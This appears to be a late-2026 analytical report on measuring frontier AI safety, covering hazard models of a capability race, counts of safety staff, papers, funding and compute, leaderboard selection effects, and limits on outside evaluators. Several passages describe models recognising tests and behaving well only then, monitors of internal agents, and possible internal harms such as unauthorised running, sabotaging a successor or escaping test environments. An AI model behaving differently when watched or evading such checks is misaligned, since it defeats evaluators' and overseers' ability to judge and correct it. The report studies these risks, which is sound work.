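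F is the capability of the company's best model, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. h(F) is the danger from a model of that capability existing, which accumulates each month. k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard.

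The two speeds can therefore be compared, because growing capability doubles the hazard at some rate and safety research halves it at another. Gan bases the model's numbers on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

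| Hazard in the scenario | Rate per month |
|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0047 |
| After 18 months, with no safety knowledge | 5.6 |
| After 18 months, with 5 per cent of computing power on safety | 1.20 |
| Ceiling that regulators might set | 0.049 |

Without safety research, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold, or roughly ten doublings. (The hazard can exceed 1 because it is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, not its probability.) Devoting 5 per cent of computing power to safety research would halve the hazard a little over twice in the same period. In this scenario, safety is therefore slower than capability by about eight doublings in 18 months. Slowing down narrows the difference by giving safety knowledge more time to build up, although each extra month with a dangerous model also adds some hazard.

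In Gan's model, the company needs almost six halvings to bring the final model under the ceiling. If it put all its computing power into safety research, it would get one every 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months. That is only 2.7 times as fast as at the usual 5 per cent, despite using 20 times the computing power, because Gan assumes that extra research brings diminishing returns.

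Gan sets a deadline of 30 months, assuming that a rival would overtake the company if it took more than a year longer than it would at full speed. The company can then meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan also works out a policy that meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At the 69 per cent level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services under the policy.

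All these results depend on how much hazard safety research removes, and Gan writes that "[n]obody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." In the model, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Gan derived this figure from one judgement by the AI Futures Project, which supposed that strict oversight by outside assessors would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treated that oversight as a 12-month pause at the start and solved for the productivity that would produce the same reduction. If the group had said 60 per cent instead of 40, the same equation would give about 3.6 per cent a month, less than half as much.

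The 75 per cent is also a judgement, and other forecasters put the risk far lower. Gan cites an estimate of 25 per cent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers gave a median of 5 to 10 per cent. He finds that a lower risk leaves the required productivity unchanged, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. A government that kept its ceiling fixed would meet it much more easily if the initial risk were smaller. The model is best read as an account of which facts would matter, because its probabilities depend on its assumptions.

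*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends that one-company model to three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but counts only its own share of the risk. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would cut it only to 54 per cent.

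One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan takes the same view of the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could reduce the danger by increasing safety effort, but in the model they would not slow the race.

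### The leader and the rest

The four scales agree more about the rest of the field than about its leaders.

| Scale | Leading developers | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Joint index | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed at low risk while their capability rose | Risk rose or swung widely at several companies |
| Margin in months | Longer where safeguards last hours, and shrinking if capability speeds up | Negative where basic jailbreaks work on capable models, and unlimited for open weights |
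| Thresholds | Written levels exist but differ, and companies can change them | Often no levels to check |
| Hazard | Safety research is far too slow at full speed, if the scenario is right | Rivals limit how long a leader can pause and add danger of their own |

The leading firms look good on the joint indices mainly because those indices test misuse of present models. They look bad in the hazard models because those models concern control over much more capable systems and assume a steep rise in danger. Both results can be right. A company's models can refuse nearly every request for help with a weapon while the company still has no proven way to control the system it plans to build next year. The good results on misuse are better supported, because the indices rest on measurements and the hazard models on judgements, but they do not show whether companies can control future systems.

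None of the scales handles a lagging company well. A joint index can rate such a company as safe because its model is weak. Neither of Gan's models includes a firm that catches up in capability without catching up in safety, because the first treats rivals only as a deadline and the second gives every company the same technology and safety effort. That case is the most relevant to misuse, and the margin in months is the only one of the four measures that shows it directly.

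When one firm pulls ahead in capability, its followers can have more time to prepare safeguards than it does. They can see what the leader's model does and start work before their own models get that far. Companies took between three and 16 months to match OpenAI's o1, so a follower that began on the day of its release would have had at least three months to prepare. Some followers do not use the time, judging by the weak refusals of recent open-weight models. The leader has to forecast its own next model without such notice, and estimates of the pace of progress can change quickly. The official estimate of the doubling time for cyber ability fell from eight months to 4.7 months in a single quarter.

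## Counting the people, papers, money and compute spent on safety

The results of safety work have no common unit, so people often measure its inputs instead. They can count researchers, papers, dollars and computing power, and compare each with the total for AI as a whole. These figures are also available before a company's next model exists to be tested. But someone has to decide what counts as safety, and that decision can change the totals several-fold.

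### Research staff

People who count safety researchers usually list the organisations they know of and estimate the full-time safety staff at each. One tally from September 2025, compiled from web searches and the organisations' own sites, came to about 620 people in technical research at 68 active organisations. About 490 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of roughly 1,100. The same method gave about 400 in 2022.

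The tally covers only organisations known for safety work, so it misses academics who study the same problems under another name. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university institute, estimated that 18 technical researchers worked there, not the 10 in the tally, which also lists a nonprofit called Apart Research twice. Counting trainees would change the total far more, because AI safety fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, at least three times the number of technical staff.

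Estimates of safety staff differ most for the companies. The 2025 tally has 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. In March, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that four companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. She called the estimate rough. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain the 13-fold difference for OpenAI. Olson's count probably also includes people who work on the safety of current products, such as filters and misuse investigations.

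The companies could settle how many people they have working on safety, but they have not. The Future of Life Institute asked them to list their technical safety teams with the number of full-time staff, and to separate product safety from longer-term research. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. OpenAI named eight groups and projects but did not say how many people work on any of them.

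The share of staff working on safety also depends on how many other people a company hires. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in openings for go-to-market roles, the jobs that sell and deploy products. If Olson's four companies doubled their workforce by hiring only salespeople, the safety share would fall from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent without any safety researcher leaving. Headcounts can also hide departures, because new recruits may have less experience than the people they replace. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half the staff who had worked on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024.

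### Publications

For years, people quoted a Georgetown University finding that about 2 per cent of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety (DailyAI, *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*, 2024). A newer count used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

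The two counts cannot be combined into one series. The conference figure for 2019 to 2022 is 0.7 per cent, about a third of Georgetown's for nearly the same years. The conference count puts fairness, truthfulness and explainability in separate classes and leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Interpretability accounts for 28 per cent of its safety papers, while only nine cover control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it is untrustworthy) and three cover biological risk.

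For companies, the Future of Life Institute extended an existing list of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned AI. The list excludes capability research, work on hallucinations and the reports that accompany new models.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
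| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of three companies' output by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, although Anthropic's number of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

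Both results can be true if Anthropic's other announcements grew faster. But readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, and Finke agreed to redo the count. They also objected to the denominator. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share, and none of the three companies publishes most of its research on improving language models. So published work cannot show how a company divides its effort between making its main models safer and making them more capable.

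### Money

The most detailed public record of philanthropic funding for AI safety is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), kept by Manifund, which also makes grants. The 1 November edition lists 13 funders, whose rows add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied $409 million of the 2025 total, or 72 per cent, though there are three versions of this figure.

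| What counts as Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding | 2025 total |
|---|---|
| Grants from its fund for advanced AI | $324 million |
| Its own total for technical safety, security and building the field | $351 million |
| The AI fund plus its fund for global catastrophic risks | $409 million |

Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, so comparing it with $409 million overstates the growth in AI safety funding by an unknown amount. Its public database also omits a $160 million grant that it announced in July.

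The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the second-largest funder listed for 2026, at an expected $250 million. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. In June it was finalising grants worth at least $130 million, but by November it had not published a list of them. Other figures are guesses based on little evidence. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is $200 million, a target from job advertisements it has since removed. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million by doubling the rise in Longview's published total over the first half of the year.

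The record omits what companies spend on their own safety teams. If each of the 373 people Olson counted cost $1 million a year in pay and equipment, a figure invented for illustration, company spending would be $373 million, or about two-thirds of the philanthropic total for 2025.

Some grants pay for measuring capability. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support. Whether this counts as safety spending is debatable, because Epoch AI's work helps governments anticipate risks but does not make any model safer.

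### Computing power

Computing power is the input with the weakest evidence. The 5 per cent safety share in Gan's hazard models is an assumption. In September 2026 Epoch AI released its first data on computing use at five leading companies, as announced on its *Leading AI companies* page. Total use would supply the denominator of a safety share, but the numerator depends on how much computing each company uses for safety.

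The share of computing power a company devotes to safety also depends on what it counts as safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that one of its most capable reasoning models, running at maximum effort, reviews the work of its internal coding agents and raises an alert when they act against a user's intent or company rules. This monitoring is a safety measure, but it is also part of running the agents. If a company used 2 per cent of its computing power for safety researchers' experiments, 1 per cent for refusal training and 3 per cent for filters and monitors, it could truthfully report a safety share of 2, 3 or 6 per cent. The widest figure would rise whenever customers used the products more, even if safety research had stopped.

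### Where safety research comes from

Among companies, safety research comes mostly from the firms that lead on capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 114 of the 127 papers (90 per cent) on the Future of Life Institute's list, and the same three set every record on the ECI. The papers are spread more evenly than the records. The Herfindahl index for papers is 0.29, equivalent to about three and a half equal-sized firms, compared with one and a half firms for records. OpenAI supplied about four-fifths of the rise in the capability record but wrote 22 per cent of the papers.

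The Institute found no qualifying papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. These companies may still do safety research, and reviewers credited Z.ai with some that it builds into its products, but they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The Institute also identified no grant or mentoring programme for outside researchers at six lower-ranked companies: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and OpenAI has given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million that the AI Security Institute created.

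The leading companies produce a much smaller share of safety papers across the whole field. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the conference safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which is at most a tenth of the total. Anthropic comes first on the Institute's list, and the order differs partly because conference counts miss what companies publish on their own sites. About three-quarters of the papers had no detectable link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder, and most of those probably came from universities. The share of papers with such a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so researchers outside the established safety groups account for most of the growth.

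Staff figures support this only under the narrow definition. In the 2025 tally, university groups had about 130 technical researchers, four large companies had 90 and Britain's AI Security Institute had 50, with most of the rest at nonprofits and start-ups. Using Olson's count of 373 for the companies instead of 90 would raise their share of the total from about a seventh to two-fifths.

### Whether methods spread between firms

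If one company finds a better way to make models safe, the rest of the field benefits only when other companies can learn the method, can use it on their own models and choose to do so.

One reader of Finke's analysis observed that the leading companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a more capable model, but that many still publish commercially useful safety work. OpenAI has released tests of whether a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, and has argued in print against training models on that reasoning, because they may learn to hide what they are doing. Z.ai endorsed the same principle in the Future of Life Institute's survey, which suggests the idea has spread, though a survey answer does not show what happens in training. However, Finke reports that safety researchers at Google DeepMind described more difficulty in getting resources or permission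 to publish.

Whether another company can use a method depends partly on how it releases its models.

| Method | Use to a developer of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works at release, but users can train it away |
| Filters around a product | Protect only the developer's own service |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Works while the model is inside the company |
| Interpretability | Works, and outsiders can apply it to the released model |
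| Deliberately training a model for dangerous tasks before release | Shows how dangerous the model could become in other hands |

OpenAI used and published the last of these methods for its own open-weight models. It did not apply the method to GPT-5.5, arguing that tests on a version without refusal training were enough for a model whose weights stay private. Because developers cannot keep filters on a model once it is downloaded, better filters at OpenAI or Anthropic will do little for open-weight models, even if the companies publish every detail.

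Open-weight companies with no safety papers of their own still supply much of the material that outside researchers can examine freely. DeepSeek has released versions of its models from partway through training, which are useful for studying how behaviour develops. By contrast, Anthropic reserves deeper access for a few partners that test models before release, and OpenAI reserves it for trusted outside assessors.

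Willingness is the harder condition to meet, as suggested by FAR.AI's tests, in which known defences went unused. Customers reward a company much less for copying a rival's defence than for copying its capability, because most customers never try to misuse a model.

Organised exchange might help. Contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include people from Alibaba, a Chinese state research academy, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker mostly concerned with AI risk, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for security failures before release, such as models escaping from test environments. According to Manifund, the prize was still open in November.

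### Testing the inputs against outcomes

Paper counts closely track the Future of Life Institute's overall safety scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 across the nine companies it assesses. The correlation is partly circular, because published research is one of the Institute's 37 indicators. Richer companies can also afford both more papers and better policies, which may explain some of it.

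FAR.AI's attack costs are a fairer test because they don't depend on paper counts. Google DeepMind published 40 safety papers and xAI none, yet both companies' models were cheap to break. OpenAI published fewer papers than Google DeepMind, but its model was one of the two that were expensive to break. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship, but they show that a company can do a lot of safety research and still release a poorly protected product.

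Many safety papers are not about protecting today's products, and people dispute the value of some of the largest research areas. One of the Institute's reviewers thought interpretability was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another argued that the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, came from models that complied too readily with their users, and that more training to satisfy users would not fix this. If these reviewers are right, growth in the two largest groups of safety papers, interpretability and alignment training, overstates progress.

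Companies can also raise a measure of safety input by relabeling existing work. A company could count a team that makes a chatbot more reliable as product quality one year and as safety the next. The conference count limits this problem by applying the same written criteria to every paper, but it is based only on titles and abstracts, which authors can word to get a safety label.

AI assistance makes headcounts harder to interpret. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That figure measures spending, not useful results. But if agents let one engineer do the work of three, a safety team of fixed size could produce more while its share of the company's research fell, because capability teams have the same tools and may gain more from each agent. Agents are best at tasks whose results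 a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and much capability work is of this kind. Safety work such as judging whether a model is deceiving its overseers usually takes a person.

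## What depends on data the firms control

Counts of safety staff and computing power depend on what companies choose to publish, as does much of the evidence on capability. A few companies hold nearly all the data on frontier AI, so any one of them can change a whole data series by withholding a model, altering a test or ignoring a questionnaire.

### Companies' measurements of their own research

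Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the ECI, the AECI. According to an unofficial online entry on Epoch AI, Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine its internal data and interview its staff. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's broader estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined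 tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

The choice of models affected the result. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but that adding the unreleased models rules this out.

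Readers cannot check most of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing material. METR adds that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

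Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to withhold technical methods, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic withheld only those.

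Companies' own accounts can err in either direction. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section also relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

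METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's published figures on the length of real research tasks that its systems complete in-house. At an 80 per cent success rate, that length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparable detail.

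Anthropic measured benchmark scores, while OpenAI measured everyday work. If each company published both series, readers could tell whether progress differs between the companies or only between the measures. For now, the company that publishes more detail has more influence on the debate.

### Private tests before a public ranking

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores that rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and then published only the best. Shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the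 leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner is partly the luckiest. If the versions' measured scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is:

expected gain = σ × c_N

c_N depends only on the number of versions, N, and is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues give two different simulated gains in different passages, and LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, gives a far smaller one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. We can work backwards from each gain to the spread it implies.

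| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the versions' scores differ. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread was an arbitrary choice, and correctly argues that any advantage from luck disappears as new votes arrive after release. But a version that suits Arena's voters better will keep its lead. LMArena considers this useful because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will tune their models to Arena's voters without improving them in general.

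They also ran an experiment on the live site, where two identical copies of a model from the Canadian company Cohere scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the uncertainty intervals of the identical copies overlap. The first gap is therefore noise, but a company that picks its best score benefits from this noise.

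Part of the dispute is about data, because developers can train on the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and complained that the study undercounted them. The study's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

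Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a related test. LMArena pointed out that this test has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

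In its first public reply, LMArena said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison complained that this skipped over the paper's point, which is that a company that sees all the scores before it chooses which model to release has already selected the best one. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three. The policy that LMArena published in September 2025 still lets every developer test several private versions, but it marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the developer tuned the model to the leaderboard.

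The ECI leaves out head-to-head rankings, so these problems do not affect it directly. But the Future of Life Institute used Arena's ranking to help choose the companies it grades, so a company's private tests could influence whether it gets a safety grade.

### Companies that do not answer

On 20 April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return it. xAI had answered for every earlier edition since the first, and this time it fell from fourth place to seventh. The Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that reveals little. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's grade.

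A simple bound shows how much a silent company can matter. Suppose m of n companies are missing, and each could have any score from L to U. The mean then lies between two limits:

lowest mean = (sum of known scores + m × L) / n

highest mean = (sum of known scores + m × U) / n

The scores of the five companies that answered add up to 9.15. Each of the other four could score as low as 0, and a generous upper limit for each is Anthropic's 2.66, the best score in the index.

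| Summary of the nine companies | Silent four at 0 | Institute's actual scores | Silent four at 2.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Mean | 1.02 | 1.27 | 2.20 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.66 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The mean could lie anywhere in a range of 1.18 points, and the median in a wider one. Only the best score is unaffected, which is one reason a headline based on the leader looks so stable. The range for the mean is (m/n) × (U − L) points wide, so one silent company creates a range of 0.30 points among nine companies and 0.03 among a hundred.

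These bounds are wide because they use only the survey. The Institute also had public documents and test results, which make a score of 2.66 for Mistral very unlikely. If answering could have raised the score of each company that didn't respond by at most half a point, the mean would be no higher than 1.50. Leaving those companies out would be worse. The five that answered average 1.83 and the other four 0.58, so the respondents' average makes the field look much safer than the Institute's reviewers judged it to be.

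Even complete answers would leave a gap. The Institute cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

### Models that outsiders never see

Anthropic finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. It had released none of them when METR published its findings, so public indices could not include them.

A single decision of this kind can change the public frontier. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.5 Pro for internal use, the ECI record on 23 April 2026 would have been 3.4 points lower, about three months of progress at the recent rate, even though the most capable system in existence would have been the same. Governments can also interfere with the record. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing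 national security. Epoch AI's September edition still lists the model as the June record.

Unreleased models matter even more for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists ways a model could do harm inside a company, such as running without permission or sabotaging its successor. The risk depends heavily on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the finished product reveals nothing about those procedures. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the kind of embedded evaluation it recommends, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

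### Models that recognise a test

Outside testers can also get misleading results from models they have access to. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real tasks, recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is:

measured rate = b × (1 − r)

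If an old model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tasks and never recognises a test, testers measure 5 per cent. If its successor misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, they measure 2 per cent. Measured misbehaviour has fallen even though actual misbehaviour has doubled. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would reveal the problem, but the developer holds nearly all of them.

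### Pledges as an indicator

A company's promises are another kind of data that it controls. The Future of Life Institute describes how the four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's updated policy lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.
- Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy.
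- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments.

An index that counted companies with an intact pledge to pause unilaterally would have fallen by four, although the new wording made no model more dangerous. It would also have been falsely reassuring beforehand, because the pledges did not last long enough to constrain anyone when the companies' models came closer to their limits.

Suppose four companies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep a costly safeguard, and each will drop it if any rival does. The chance that the safeguard survives is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. An analyst who judged each company separately would estimate 80 per cent.

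Public statements can also differ from what a company is doing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay on 12 September, in the same weeks that METR was finding that his company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He was asking the whole industry to slow down, so he was not necessarily breaking a promise, but his essay would have been badly misleading as evidence of Anthropic's own pace.

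### What limits outside evaluators

Independent testing should reduce dependence on companies' own figures, but evaluators are finding it harder. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If the longest task in a test takes a person 20 hours and a model completes almost every task, evaluators can't tell from the test whether the model's time horizon is 20 hours or 200.

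METR responded by adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to real research than automatically marked programming exercises, but they need human judges, who are slower and can disagree.

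Testers are also short of time and money. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers got only days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Testers often shared one connection with a usage cap, which ruled out large experiments. Harder tests are also expensive to build. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp said that a realistic hacking benchmark would need secret software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and which foreign governments also bid for. For a benchmark with 50 such flaws, the flaws alone would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

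Access is voluntary, so evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some outside testers, which limits those testers' independence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

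Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

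| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

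Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

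Under these rules, readers will at least learn where the gaps are. But the rules resemble the terms of METR's work at Anthropic, and the public report on that work left out most of the key evidence. McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, they end in mid-March 2027, so in December 2026 the programme had agreements but no complete set of findings.

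Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC story, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

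### Reporting laws and audits

Laws could give outsiders information without relying on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Illinois law also requires independent audits.

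The three laws all define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The companies' own definitions differ widely. xAI's policy sets the level at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's policy of April 2025 refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An auditor who checked each company only against its own policy would hold OpenAI to a much looser standard than xAI, so the common definition makes the companies easier to compare.

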